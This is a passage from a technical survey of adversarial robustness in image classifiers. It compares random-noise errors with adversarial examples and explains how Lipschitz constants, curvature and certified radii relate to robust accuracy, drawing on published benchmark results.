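One likely reason for the difference is that the attacks were not minimal. Moving in a single gradient direction gives only an upper limit on the distance to the boundary, as Sutton and colleagues point out, and a more thorough search would often find a closer point. If the boundary were flat and typically lay at about 60% of the attack length, it could produce the 41% in the last column. Explaining the flips at smaller radii this way requires larger overestimates of the distance, but for far fewer images. The step of about 0.02 between trial lengths also causes some overestimates, which matters for images very close to the boundary and may be why noise no longer than the attack still flipped a few images.

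Two of their examples fit this account. An attack of length 1.94 changed the network's answer on a picture of a cat, as did 83 of 2,000 random perturbations of length 19.41. If the boundary were flat, that success rate would put it 0.61 from the picture, less than a third of the attack length. For a picture of an airplane, the attack length was 0.39, and 4 of 2,000 random perturbations of length 3.92 succeeded, which would put a flat boundary about 0.20 away.

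The other possible explanation is curvature. A boundary can be nearly flat close to an image but bend around it farther out, and noise ten times as long as the attack reaches far past the nearest part of the boundary. One perturbation of the cat changed a pixel value by 1.83, nearly twice the range from black to white. The share of images flipped at ten times the attack length also varied between problems, from 6% to 45%. Running a stronger attack on the same images would help separate the two explanations, because it would lower the attack lengths without changing the curvature.

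The gap was wider on ImageNet, as the theory predicts for more dimensions. Sutton and colleagues tested two standard networks whose inputs have 150,528 values. Their attack succeeded on 94.2% of photographs for ResNet50 and 97.07% for VGG19. Random perturbations at ten times the attack length flipped only 2.5% of the attackable photographs for ResNet50 and 1.4% for VGG19, and shorter ones flipped almost none. These shares are still far above the flat-boundary prediction of about 10^−329 per draw.

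### A case where random noise succeeds

Sutton and colleagues also constructed a case in which random noise does cause misclassifications. They cut a ball of radius 1 in half and spread each class evenly over one half. The flat face between the halves is the decision boundary, and the classifier makes no mistakes without noise. When the number of dimensions, d, is large, nearly all the points lie very close to that face, typically about 1/√d away. Noise of length 1 also moves a point towards or away from the face by about 1/√d. Both distances shrink at the same rate as d grows, so the chance that noise pushes a point across the boundary settles at about one in four instead of falling to zero.

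But if the halves move apart so that every point is at least 0.1 from the boundary, their bound on the chance that noise of length 1 crosses it in 3,072 dimensions is about 5 × 10^−8. They conclude that some separation between typical data and the boundary is why random tests miss adversarial examples. If all of a network's images lay extremely close to the boundary, the network would fail under light noise and its developers would notice.

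The example is consistent with the flat-boundary formula. Noise of length 1 still moves each point only about 1/√d towards the boundary, but the points in the two half-balls are so close to the boundary that the smallest adversarial change is also about 1/√d. On CIFAR-10, this would correspond to the last row of the first table, where noise often succeeds.

### Errors in noise as evidence of errors nearby

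Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, used the same geometry to argue for a close link between the two kinds of failure. They started from the share μ of noisy copies of an image that a network mislabels and solved the formula for the distance to the nearest error:

ε = −σ Φ⁻¹(μ).

Here Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of Φ, and Φ⁻¹(μ) is negative for any μ below one half. If a network with a flat boundary mislabels 1% of noisy copies at σ = 0.1, the nearest error is about 0.23 from the original image. In three dimensions this would be unremarkable, because a typical noisy copy is 0.17 away. In the 3,072 dimensions of a CIFAR-10 image, a typical noisy copy is 5.54 away, so the 1% error rate implies an error more than 20 times closer than the typical noisy copy.

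To test this, Ford and colleagues found the noise level at which a network mislabelled 1% of the noisy copies of each test image, then searched for the nearest error with projected gradient descent. They tested CIFAR-10 and ImageNet networks trained ordinarily or on noisy images, and the adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues. For most images, the nearest error they found was about as far away as the formula predicts from the error rate in noise. The adversarially trained network deviated most from the prediction, with errors farther away than its performance in noise would suggest.

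Individual images can depart from the formula too. When Ford and colleagues added noise with σ = 0.08 to a photograph of a panda, an ImageNet network classified 0.1% of the copies as a miniature poodle. The formula predicts that the nearest image classified as a poodle is at a distance of 0.246, and an attack aimed at that class found one at 0.189. But an attack that allowed any wrong class found an image classified as an indri, a kind of lemur, at only 0.024.

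They also used the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, which doesn't require a flat boundary. If a share μ of an image's noisy copies are errors, with μ below one half, then at least half of the copies lie within −σΦ⁻¹(μ) of an error. No other shape with the same error rate puts the typical copy farther from an error than a flat boundary does. At σ = 0.1 and an error rate of 1%, at least half of the noisy copies are therefore within 0.23 of an error.

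This theorem applies to the noisy copies and guarantees nothing about the original image. A network could be right everywhere within a distance of 5 from an image, leaving no adversarial examples in that range, and wrong everywhere beyond. Noise with σ = 0.1 has a length of about 5.54, so it would cause an error almost every time. For the original image, the link between nearby adversarial examples and errors in noise therefore depends on the measurements, which show that most real boundaries do not curve around images in this way.

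### How both findings hold

Sutton and colleagues recommend against using random noise to look for adversarial examples, while Ford and colleagues recommend measuring errors in noise as evidence of adversarial weakness. These recommendations are compatible because they involve different amounts of noise. Sutton and colleagues use noise whose length is a small multiple of the attack length and find that failures are extremely rare. Ford and colleagues increase the noise until failures are common enough to count, which on CIFAR-10 takes noise about 24 times as long as the distance to the boundary. They then calculate how close the nearest error should be.

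Correct outputs under light noise are therefore almost no evidence of worst-case consistency. Under heavy noise, even a low error rate is evidence of nearby adversarial examples, and ruling them out would require an extremely low one. Ford and colleagues calculate that, if the boundary is flat, the error rate on ImageNet at σ = 0.6 would have to be below 10^−15 for the nearest error to be more than 5 away. A network they trained at that noise level still mislabelled about 40% of noisy test photographs.

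Sutton and colleagues also criticize methods that certify robustness by adding noise, which they expect to need exponentially many samples. This criticism is too broad, because randomized smoothing certifies a majority vote over noisy copies of the input, and none of those copies has to be an adversarial example.

Measuring errors in noise can also reveal defences that do not work. Ford and colleagues tested several published defences for ImageNet, such as compressing or randomly resizing the image before classifying it. Other researchers had already shown that these defences only made gradients useless to an attacker and left the adversarial examples in place. None of them improved accuracy in Gaussian noise, so this quick test would have raised doubts about them early.

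But the test can also mislead in the other direction. The MNIST network of Mądry and colleagues resists small ℓ∞ changes, yet it labelled only 78.2% of digits correctly in noise with σ = 0.3, compared with 96.9% for an ordinary network. Ford and colleagues attribute this to a shortcut on MNIST, where a network can erase small changes by turning each pixel black or white. The link between errors in noise and adversarial examples requires a nearly flat decision boundary, which such a network does not have.

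### Training on noise

If the two kinds of failure are linked, training on noisy images should also protect somewhat against attack. The evidence is mixed. Sutton and colleagues trained their two-class networks on CIFAR-10 images with noise drawn from balls of three sizes. The figures below are medians over the nine problems, calculated from their test-image results.

| Radius of the noise in training | Accuracy on unaltered images | Correctly labelled images open to attack | Average attack length |
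|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95.8% | 90.0% | 0.83 |
| 3.2 | 95.1% | 96.8% | 0.56 |
| 16 | 85.7% | 96.1% | 0.83 |
| 32 | 84.6% | 97.7% | 0.95 |

The strongest noise reduced accuracy by 11 points and made the average successful attack only slightly longer. Even that increase may not reflect greater robustness, as Sutton and colleagues note, because a less accurate network mislabels many of the images nearest the boundary, and those images are then excluded from the average.

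Ford and colleagues got a better result from training on noise, which moved the nearest errors farther away and moderately improved accuracy under attack, though adversarial training did more. Differences in method may explain part of the disagreement. Sutton and colleagues counted an image as vulnerable if any change up to a length of 5 succeeded, so the share of vulnerable images can stay high even when the nearest errors move farther away. They also drew all the noise for a given network from one ball, so nearly all of it had the same length. Ford and colleagues varied the noise level from image to image, from zero upward, so their networks also learned from lightly altered images.

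Neither adversarial training nor training on noise protects against every change. In Ford and colleagues' comparison on CIFAR-10 images with the most severe loss of contrast, the ordinary network was 85.7% accurate, the adversarially trained network was 55.3% accurate, and one trained on noise with σ up to 0.1 was only 19.4% accurate.

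## Slope, Lipschitz constants and curvature as measures of smoothness

If we know an upper limit on how fast a network's scores change as the pixels change, we can use an image's margin (the gap between its two highest scores) to calculate a minimum distance to the decision boundary. No perturbation shorter than that distance can change the network's answer, so smoothness in this sense does prevent adversarial examples. However, the limits that researchers can prove for large networks are often far too high to be useful.

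### What "smooth" can mean

A classifier's label jumps at the decision boundary, so measures of smoothness apply to the scores. Suppose two images from different classes are a distance D apart, and a two-class network labels both correctly with a margin of m. From one image to the other, the difference between the two scores must fall from m to −m, at an average slope of 2m/D. It can fall evenly, or stay flat and then drop steeply near the boundary.

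A score can be smooth because its slope is small or because its curvature is low, meaning that its slope changes little from place to place. Neither property implies the other. The slope of 0.001 × sin(100t) never exceeds 0.1 in magnitude, but it swings from 0.1 to −0.1 over a distance of about 0.03. A linear function has no curvature but can be arbitrarily steep. The weighted sum of 3,072 pixel values in the previous section is linear, yet changing each value by 8/255 can shift the sum by 0.96, enough to reverse a decision with a margin of 0.5.

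Many networks use ReLU units, which replace negative numbers with zero and leave positive ones unchanged. The scores of such a network are piecewise linear, so they have no curvature inside a piece, but their slope can jump where two pieces meet.

### Lipschitz constants and gradients

The Lipschitz constant of a function g is the largest ratio of output change to input change,

L = max |g(x) − g(y)| / ‖x − y‖,

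taken over pairs of different inputs x and y. (Strictly, L is the smallest number that no ratio exceeds.) The global constant covers all possible inputs. The local constant covers only pairs within some neighbourhood, such as a perturbation ball, so it can be much smaller.

For a differentiable function on a ball, L equals the greatest length of the gradient anywhere in the ball. The right measure of that length depends on how we measure perturbations. Suppose the gradient is (3, −4), so g rises by 3 per unit of the first input and falls by 4 per unit of the second. The table shows the step of size 1 that raises g most under each of three measures of step size. The ℓ1 length is the sum of the absolute changes in the inputs.

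| Measure of the step | Best step of size 1 | Rise in g | Matching length of the gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ2 | (0.6, −0.8) | 5 | ℓ2 |
| ℓ∞ | (1, −1) | 7 | ℓ1 |
| ℓ1 | (0, −1) | 4 | ℓ∞ |

*Principles of Lipschitz continuity in neural networks* (2026) gives the general rule that sensitivity to ℓp perturbations is measured by the ℓq length of the gradient, where 1/p + 1/q = 1. The choice of p matters a great deal for images. The weighted sum with 3,072 weights of ±0.01 has a Lipschitz constant of 0.55 if the attacker's limit is in ℓ2 (the gradient's ℓ2 length) and 30.7 if it is in ℓ∞ (the gradient's ℓ1 length).

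ReLU networks have no gradient at the points where their linear pieces meet. Jordan and Dimakis (2020), in *Exactly Computing the Local Lipschitz Constant of ReLU networks*, proved that the link between slope and the Lipschitz constant still holds if the slopes of the neighbouring pieces and their weighted averages are included. Standard software can compute the wrong slope at these points. For example, if σ is the ReLU function, then 2x − σ(x) + σ(−x) always equals x and has a slope of 1, but PyTorch computes a slope of 2 at x = 0. Jordan and Dimakis also proved that such errors can occur only for a set of networks with measure zero, so they rarely matter in practice.

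### From a margin to a guaranteed radius

A Lipschitz constant and a margin together give a certificate. Let c be the class the network predicts for x, and let m be the margin. For every other class j, let g_j be the score of c minus the score of j, and suppose each g_j changes by at most L per unit of distance.

1. At x, every g_j is at least m, because the runner-up has the smallest gap.
2. A perturbation δ changes each g_j by at most L‖δ‖.
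3. Every g_j is therefore at least m − L‖δ‖ at x + δ.
4. If ‖δ‖ is less than m/L, this number is positive, so c still has the highest score.

The label therefore cannot change within a radius of m/L. Hein and Andriushchenko (2017), in *Formal Guarantees on the Robustness of a Classifier against Adversarial Manipulation*, proved a version that needs only a local constant. The change in g_j between x and x + δ is the integral of its slope along the straight line between them. If that line stays inside a ball of radius R around x, the largest slope in the ball limits the change. Taking L to be that largest slope, the guaranteed radius is min(m/L, R), since L bounds the slope only inside the ball.

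The best choice of R balances a larger ball against the larger L that can come with it. Suppose the margin m is 10, and L is 4 within radius 1, 5 within radius 2 and 8 within radius 3. The smallest ball gives m/L = 2.5 but guarantees only a radius of 1, because its L may not hold outside the ball. The middle ball guarantees a radius of 2, and the largest guarantees 1.25.

Each rival class can also have its own constant, which may show that the runner-up does not have the smallest guaranteed distance. If the runner-up trails by 10 and that gap has a Lipschitz constant of 5, its guaranteed distance is 2. A third class that trails by 12 with a constant of 12 has a guaranteed distance of 1.

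The margin m and the Lipschitz constant L are meaningful only together. Multiplying all scores by 10 multiplies both by 10 but leaves every label and the ratio m/L unchanged. A report of a small Lipschitz constant is therefore uninformative unless it also gives the margins.

Hein and Andriushchenko point out that the guarantee is exact for linear classifiers. In the example with 3,072 weights and a margin of 0.5, it gives an ℓ∞ radius of 0.5/30.7, or about 4.2/255. An attacker who can change every value by slightly more than this can reach the boundary, as long as every value stays between 0 and 1.

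For other classifiers, a large L relative to the margin does not imply that an adversarial example exists. Suppose the gap between two scores along some line is 10 + sin(100t). Its slope reaches 100, so the certificate at t = 0 covers only a distance of 0.1. But the gap never falls below 9, so the label never changes. The steepest slope may also occur far from any real image, or it may lead away from the boundary.

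Hein and Andriushchenko made a similar argument against global constants. An ideal robust classifier has nearly constant scores over large regions, with sharp transitions between them. These transitions determine its global Lipschitz constant, although most images are far from any transition. They also warned against bounding each score separately. If two scores rise steeply together, each has a large Lipschitz constant, but the gap between them barely changes. For networks with one hidden layer, their local bounds were up to eight times smaller than those from the global method of Szegedy and colleagues.

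### Multiplying the layers

Szegedy and colleagues bounded the Lipschitz constant of a network one layer at a time. A layer's weight matrix can stretch the difference between two inputs by at most a certain factor, called its spectral norm. Adding biases leaves the difference unchanged, and ReLU never enlarges it. The product of the layers' spectral norms is therefore an upper bound on the network's Lipschitz constant.

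"Intriguing properties of neural networks" gives bounds for AlexNet's layers of 2.75, 10, 7, 7.5, 11, 3.12, 4 and 4. Their product, about 793,000, bounds the ℓ2 change in the vector of scores per unit of ℓ2 change in the image. The gap between two scores can change by up to √2 times as much, because one can rise while the other falls. An image with a margin of 10 therefore has a certified ℓ2 radius of 10/(√2 × 793,000), or about 9 × 10^−6. The calculation leaves out AlexNet's contrast-normalisation layers, and including them may increase the bound.

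This certified radius is too small to be useful. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, the smallest possible change to an 8-bit image alters one value by 1/255, more than 400 times the certified radius. The adversarial changes that Szegedy and colleagues found for AlexNet averaged 0.0065 per pixel value, or an ℓ2 length of about 2.5 for an image with 150,528 values. For a typical image with a margin of 10, the certificate and the attack together would show only that the boundary is between 0.000009 and 2.5 away.

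Szegedy and colleagues said that these are upper bounds, and that large bounds do not show that adversarial examples exist. Small enough bounds would rule such examples out. The AlexNet figures are therefore compatible with the network's instability but do not explain it.

The product of the layers' spectral norms usually overestimates the network's Lipschitz constant because no single change to the input is stretched by the maximum amount at every layer. Suppose one layer multiplies its first input by 3 and its second by 0.5, and the next layer does the reverse. Each layer has a spectral norm of 3, so the product is 9, but the two layers together multiply both inputs by only 1.5.

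Scaman and Virmaux (2018), in *Lipschitz regularity of deep neural networks*, studied how this error grows with depth. In an idealised case where each layer strongly stretches one random direction, the product overestimates by a factor of about π for every set of ReLU units between layers. With five layers of weights, that is π⁴, or nearly 100. Their method, SeqLip, reduces the error by considering neighbouring layers in pairs. They checked how close the bounds were to the true values by training networks with only two inputs, where measuring the slope on a fine grid of points gives nearly its maximum.

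| Layers | Product of layer norms | SeqLip | Steepest slope on the grid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 33 | 21 | 6.6 |
| 5 | 134 | 73 | 7.1 |
| 7 | 295 | 130 | 6.5 |
| 10 | 19,248 | 2,463 | 17.1 |

With ten layers, the product is more than 1,000 times too large. The steepest slope rose less than threefold, so most of the growth in the bound is error.

For AlexNet weights different from those Szegedy and colleagues used, the product was 36 million and SeqLip gave about 5.5 million. Scaman and Virmaux suspected the product was well above the true Lipschitz constant but could not determine by how much, because no grid can cover the inputs of an image classifier.

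### Searching, sampling and exact computation

L is at least as large as the ratio of the change in score to the distance between any two inputs, and at least as large as the length of the gradient at any point. Searching for steep places therefore gives lower bounds on L. One method moves two inputs by gradient steps to increase the ratio between them. Scaman and Virmaux note that trying to increase the length of the gradient fails for ReLU networks, because that length is constant within each linear piece and so gives the search no direction to follow.

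A lower bound on L cannot certify a radius. If the true constant is 20 and a search finds only 10, the computed radius m/10 is twice the radius m/20 that the true constant guarantees.

*Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Weng, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) presents CLEVER, a method for estimating the maximum gradient length from a sample. CLEVER draws 500 batches of 1,024 random points from a ball around an image and records the largest gradient length in each batch. According to extreme value theory, if the gradient length has an upper limit, these batch maxima should follow a reverse Weibull distribution, which ends at that limit. CLEVER fits this distribution to the maxima, uses its end point as the estimate of L, and divides the margin by that estimate.

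The curve fitted the batch maxima well for nearly all images, but this only weakly supports the end point, which lies beyond the sampled values. The sample may miss a steep region that occupies a tiny share of the ball, in which case the region has no effect on the curve. Levy and Katz's extrapolation to rare failures has the same problem.

A CLEVER score is an estimate of a lower bound on the distance to the boundary, not a certificate, because attacks sometimes succeed at smaller distances. On Inception-v3, ℓ2 attacks did so for 15% to 25% of images, depending on the target class, compared with at most 4% on two other ImageNet networks. Weng and colleagues reported no such cases for ℓ∞ attacks, but the ℓ∞ scores were so low that this is a weak test. On ResNet-50, for example, the average score for a random target class was 0.002, while the better of two attacks succeeded at a distance of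 0.012.

The local Lipschitz constant can be computed exactly for small ReLU networks. Each unit is either on or off at a given input, and which units are on determines the gradient. Jordan and Dimakis represent each unit's state as a 0-or-1 variable and describe the network and its gradient with linear constraints. A standard solver then finds the largest ℓ1 or ℓ∞ norm of the gradient in the region. Stopping the solver early still gives a valid upper bound.

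Their method made it possible to measure the other methods' errors. The table covers small networks with three hidden layers, which distinguished handwritten 1s from 7s or classified artificial data. A figure of +213% means the method's answer was about three times the true constant. LipSDP, which another group developed, treats each unit as an unknown function with a slope between 0 and 1, and solves one large optimisation problem for the whole network.

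| Method | Kind of result | Error, digits | Error, artificial data | Seconds, digits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest randomly sampled gradient | Lower bound | −42% | −33% | 0.3 |
| CLEVER | Estimate | −37% | +28% | 21 |
| Jordan and Dimakis's method | Exact | 0% | 0% | 69 |
| The same, allowing fractions between 0 and 1 | Upper bound | +39% | +362% | 0.2 |
| LipSDP | Upper bound | +114% | +39% | 21 |
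| SeqLip | Estimate | +120% | +99% | 0.02 |
| Product of layer norms | Upper bound | +213% | +997% | under 0.001 |

CLEVER's estimate for the digits was 37% too low, which would make the resulting radius about 1.6 times the one computed from the true constant. No upper bound was best on both tasks. The errors also grew during training, so an estimate can rise partly because it is becoming less accurate. Jordan and Dimakis computed exact values and found that the true constant also rose during training, and that a common penalty on large weights increased it further. Adversarial training kept the constant lower than the other methods they compared. These results come from a single artificial dataset.

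The exact method is unlikely to work for large image classifiers. Scaman and Virmaux proved that computing L exactly is NP-hard even for two-layer networks, so there is almost certainly no fast method that works for every network. Jordan and Dimakis proved that, under a standard assumption, no fast method can guarantee an answer within a factor that grows almost in proportion to the network's size. *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (2025) cites a stronger result for three-layer networks, where guaranteeing any fixed factor is NP-hard. It adds that, under the same assumption, the time needed grows very quickly with the number of inputs. These theorems describe the worst case, and L may be much easier to compute for a particular trained network.

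### Tighter bounds for small regions

An upper bound can be tighter if it only has to hold near one image. *ECLipsE-Gen-Local* (Xu and Sivaranjani, 2025) extends LipSDP in this way. Over all possible inputs, the slope of a tanh unit can be anywhere from just above 0 to 1, but if the unit's input stays between 1 and 2 throughout the ball around the image, its slope stays between about 0.07 and 0.42. A ReLU unit acts as a linear function if its input stays positive or stays negative throughout the ball, with a slope of 1 for positive inputs and 0 for negative ones.

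The method works through the network one layer at a time. At each layer, it uses the Lipschitz bound for the preceding layers to limit how much each unit's input can change within the ball. This restricts the slopes the unit can have, and the method uses that narrower range of slopes to bound the next layer. Because it solves a small problem for each layer instead of a large one for the whole network, its computing time grows only in proportion to the number of layers.

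The result is a strict upper bound, so it can support a certificate. As the ball shrinks, the bound approaches the length of the gradient at the centre, which is the smallest value it could have. Xu and Sivaranjani report much tighter bounds than global methods give, and large savings in time. They tested fully connected networks, either randomly generated or trained on MNIST, so these results don't show how tight the bounds would be for a large photograph classifier. Another way to get a useful certificate is to build the network to have a small Lipschitz constant.

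### Average slope

A Lipschitz constant depends on the steepest place in a region, even if no real input is near it. Dohmatob and Bietti (2022), in *On the (Non-)Robustness of Two-Layer Neural Networks in Different Learning Regimes*, instead measure the root-mean-square slope over the data,

S = √( E ‖∇f(x)‖² ),

where x is a randomly drawn input and f is the network's output. The square of S is known as the Dirichlet energy.

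An attack that moves x by at most a very small distance δ can change f by at most about δ times the length of the gradient at x. The root-mean-square of these largest changes over the data is therefore about δ × S. This averages over inputs but uses the worst perturbation of each one, whereas average-case consistency averages over the perturbations.

S is never larger than the Lipschitz constant. The two are equal for a linear function but can differ greatly for other functions. Suppose inputs have 3,072 independent coordinates, each following a standard normal distribution, and f(x) is half the square of the first coordinate. The slope at x is the absolute value of the first coordinate, so S is 1. A typical input has a length of about √3,072, or 55, and the Lipschitz constant over inputs up to that length is also about 55. The slope is that steep only when all the other coordinates are zero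 or close to it, which practically never happens in the data.

A high S shows that small changes can move the output a lot, at least on average. This is stronger evidence than a high Lipschitz constant, which may come from a region without data. But S cannot certify any individual input. If 1% of inputs have a slope of 100 and the rest have a slope of 0, S is 10, which describes neither group. S also doesn't capture what happens farther from each input, since the gradient at an image can be zero while a steep drop begins just beyond it. And for a classifier, a change in scores matters only if it exceeds the margin.

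Minimizing S is not a sensible goal either, because a constant function has an S of zero. Dohmatob and Bietti studied networks that learn a quadratic function from unlimited data. For fully trained two-layer networks, they divided S² by its value for the true function, and the test error by the error of always answering zero. These two ratios add up to 1 in the limit of many inputs and units. So a network with too few units is smoother than the true function because it has failed to learn part of it.

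### Curvature

Curvature determines how far the slope at an image remains a reliable guide. Suppose the gap between two scores is m at x, its gradient has ℓ2 length s there, and the gradient changes by at most K per unit of distance. At a distance r from x, the gap is then at least

m − s·r − ½K·r².

The middle term is the loss that the slope at x would cause if it stayed the same. The last term allows for the slope getting steeper along the way. The label cannot change while the whole expression is positive.

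With m = 10, s = 1 and K = 0.4, the expression reaches zero at r = 5. From the same values, the Lipschitz certificate guarantees a radius of only about 3.9, even with the best choice of R. Its radius is smaller because the slope within radius R can be at most 1 + 0.4R, and the certificate applies that maximum to the whole distance from x. If K were zero, the gap would be linear and the boundary would be exactly 10 away.

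Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *On Extensions of CLEVER*, proved a robustness guarantee for twice-differentiable classifiers and used extreme value theory to estimate its radius. Ordinary ReLU networks are not twice differentiable. Their second derivatives are zero inside every linear piece, so averaging them gives zero curvature, however much the slope changes between pieces. Comparing the gradients at two nearby points is more informative.

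Low curvature alone does not rule out adversarial examples, since a steep linear function has many of them. It makes them easier to find, because the gradient at x is then nearly parallel to the shortest path to the boundary, and m/s is a good estimate of the distance. High curvature does not by itself imply that adversarial examples exist, since the gap 10 + sin(100t) has a second derivative of up to 10,000 but never changes sign.

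The curvature of the scores also differs from the curvature of the decision boundary, which Fawzi and colleagues' theorem uses. Suppose a two-class network has a score gap of t, where t is the distance from a flat boundary. Replacing the gap with t³ curves the scores without changing the boundary or any label. For an input at t = 1, the largest radius that a local Lipschitz constant can certify falls from 1 to about 0.22, although the boundary is still 1 away.

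## How closely measured smoothness tracks adversarial failure

Networks that resist adversarial attacks are usually much smoother around real images than those that don't. But two networks with almost the same estimated Lipschitz constant can differ twofold in robust accuracy, and some networks appear smooth only because the estimate fails.

### Measurements across training methods

Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, trained networks in six ways and compared the networks' smoothness with their robust accuracy. They used the image datasets MNIST, CIFAR-10, SVHN (photographs of house numbers) and Restricted ImageNet (a subset of the ImageNet classes).

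For each test image x, they searched the ℓ∞ ball around it for the point x′ with the largest ratio

‖f(x) − f(x′)‖₁ / ‖x − x′‖∞,

where f(x) is the network's list of outputs. The top of the fraction adds up the sizes of the changes in all the outputs, and the bottom is the largest change to any pixel value. The search took ten gradient steps, each a fifth of the radius. The average of these largest ratios over the test images is the empirical Lipschitz constant, shown as L in the table. To estimate robust accuracy, Yang and colleagues used projected gradient descent, also with ten steps of that size. The radius was 0.031 (about 8/255) on CIFAR-10 and 0.005 on Restricted ImageNet.

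Gradient regularisation penalises a steep loss at the training images, and locally linear regularisation penalises a loss that departs from linearity within the ball. Robust self-training mixes the loss on unaltered images with the loss on attacked images, which is weighted by λ. In TRADES, a higher β increases the penalty for predictions that disagree within the ball.

| Training | L, CIFAR-10 | Robust accuracy, CIFAR-10 | L, Restricted ImageNet | Robust accuracy, Restricted ImageNet |
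|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 425.7 | 0.0% | 32,229 | 7.9% |
| Locally linear regularisation | 94.7 | 22.1% | 4,796 | 52.6% |
| Gradient regularisation | 28.5 | 21.3% | 887 | 62.1% |
| TRADES, β = 1 | 28.0 | 43.7% | 2,145 | 79.9% |
| Adversarial training | 26.2 | 43.5% | 288 | 82.3% |
| Robust self-training, λ = 0.5 | 20.7 | 39.6% | 452 | 79.2% |
| TRADES, β = 6 | 13.1 | 48.6% | 201 | 82.1% |

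The ordinary network is by far the steepest and the least robust on both datasets, and TRADES with β = 6 is the smoothest and either the most robust or close to it. Yang and colleagues conclude that smoothness and robust accuracy are mostly correlated.

The exceptions are large, though. On CIFAR-10, gradient regularisation and TRADES with β = 1 differ by 2% in L, but TRADES has twice the robust accuracy. On Restricted ImageNet, the same TRADES setting has more than twice the L of gradient regularisation, but its robust accuracy is 18 points higher. Locally linear regularisation has over three times the L of gradient regularisation on CIFAR-10, but their robust accuracy is about the same.

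Yang and colleagues trained ten networks on each of these datasets, counting different settings of λ and β. The rank correlation between smoothness and robust accuracy, calculated from their figures, is 0.68 on CIFAR-10 and 0.76 on Restricted ImageNet. Without the ordinary network and the two regularised ones, it falls to 0.11 and 0.39. Seven networks are too few for a precise estimate, but most of the correlation comes from the contrast between weak and strong training methods, and L is a much weaker guide to which of the strong methods is best.

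Measured smoothness tracks robust accuracy more closely when the networks compared are two versions of one method. Yang and colleagues retrained some of their networks with dropout, which switches off randomly chosen units during training. Across SVHN and CIFAR-10, ten pairs of networks differ only in dropout. In nine of them, smoothness and robust accuracy rose together or fell together. For example, with TRADES at β = 6 on CIFAR-10, dropout lowered L from 13.1 to 8.1 and raised robust accuracy from 48.6% to 52.3%. In the tenth pair, the ordinary CIFAR-10 network had 0% robust accuracy with and without dropout.

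Extra smoothness can also reduce robust accuracy. On MNIST, with the smaller of two network designs, TRADES with β = 6 had an L of 2.9 and a robust accuracy of 93.7%, while adversarial training had an L of 8.8 and a robust accuracy of 97.2%. The smoother network misclassified more unaltered digits (2.5% against 0.7%), and those digits count as failures even if the network's scores barely change around them.

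### Comparisons across published models

*RobustBench*, which introduced the leaderboard of the same name, repeated the comparison on networks trained by many different groups. It let both points of the ratio vary within the ball, used 50 gradient steps and averaged over 256 CIFAR-10 images. The paper reports a "clear relationship" between L and robust accuracy and shows it in a plot, but doesn't give a correlation.

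They also measured L from the image to each intermediate layer, for networks of one common design. The ordinary network was the least smooth at every layer. The two most robust networks were the smoothest at the final layer, but less smooth in the middle layers than all the others except the ordinary one. A network can therefore magnify differences between images in its earlier layers and still produce stable scores. These two networks used a different nonlinear function from the others, which may have changed the scale of their intermediate outputs. To remove the effect of scale, they divided each list of outputs by its ℓ2 length before computing L. All the robust networks then had L values of the same order of magnitude at every layer.

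Robust accuracy on the leaderboard has risen a good deal since these defences began. Under AutoAttack, the network of Mądry and colleagues scores 44.04% on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. The best entry in the 2021 edition of *RobustBench* scored 66.56%. The best network now, from Bartoldson and colleagues, scores 73.71%, and *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) still lists it first. It fails on the other 26% of the test photographs. It mislabels about 6% before any attack, and an attack makes it mislabel another 20%.

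### Layer norms, width and newer results

Since the product of the layers' norms is an upper bound on L, many researchers have tried to make networks robust by keeping the norms small. Liang and Huang (2020), in *Large Norms of CNN Layers Do Not Hurt Adversarial Robustness*, tested this on CIFAR-10 with four network designs and four ways of limiting the norms, each at four strengths. Nearly every image failed at radii of 4/255 and 8/255, so they compared the networks at 1/255. The strongest setting of each method lowered robust accuracy for every design. The largest drop for ResNet-18 was from 37.0% to 20.0%. Some milder settings helped, and one that capped each layer's stretching factor at 1.5 raised ResNet-18 to 43.2%. Adversarially trained networks had layer norms at least as large as those of ordinary networks.

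A network can have large layer norms without being steep. For example, one layer can output two copies of its input, each multiplied by 1,000, and the next can subtract one copy from the other, so the output is always zero. Small norms also have a drawback, because they tend to shrink the scores and therefore the margins. Liang and Huang's results are therefore good evidence against using layer norms to measure robustness, but they do not count against the local slope near images as an explanation. Liang and Huang themselves consider that slope the property that matters.

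In *Do Wider Neural Networks Really Help Adversarial Robustness?*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2020) examined why measured smoothness is only loosely linked to robust accuracy. They measured perturbation stability, the share of images whose predicted label stays the same throughout the perturbation ball, whether or not it is right. They used TRADES to train networks of different widths on CIFAR-10 with a fixed penalty weight. Wider networks classified more unaltered images correctly, but their stability fell with every increase in width. Robust accuracy was slightly higher at five times the basic width than at ten times.

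Local smoothness directly affects stability, since a loss with local Lipschitz constant L can rise by at most εL within distance ε of the input. It has no such direct link to accuracy, since an untrained network that gives every image the same label is perfectly stable. Wu and colleagues observed that stability declined during training. They use a theory of very wide networks to argue that the local Lipschitz constant grows with width, and they recommend a heavier penalty for wider networks.

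Comparing networks of equal accuracy avoids this complication. *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Constants* (2025) compared two simple networks that both classified about 45% of CIFAR-10 images correctly but had upper bounds on L of 15.2 and 7,618.8. The network with the lower bound took larger perturbations to fool, and its accuracy fell more gradually as the perturbations grew. The networks also used different training algorithms, which may explain some of the difference. Xu and Sivaranjani likewise report that their strict local bounds align closely with robustness.

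*Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training* (November 2026) reported a result less favourable to smoothness. It combined training for a small local Lipschitz constant with different final layers. With an ordinary final layer, the training barely improved robustness except on MNIST. With a final layer that compares the image with stored prototypes, it raised the average ℓ2 change needed to flip a label on MNIST from 1.57 to 2.93. Training for smoothness helps only if something else in the network keeps the classes well apart.

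### Why equal smoothness can go with unequal robustness

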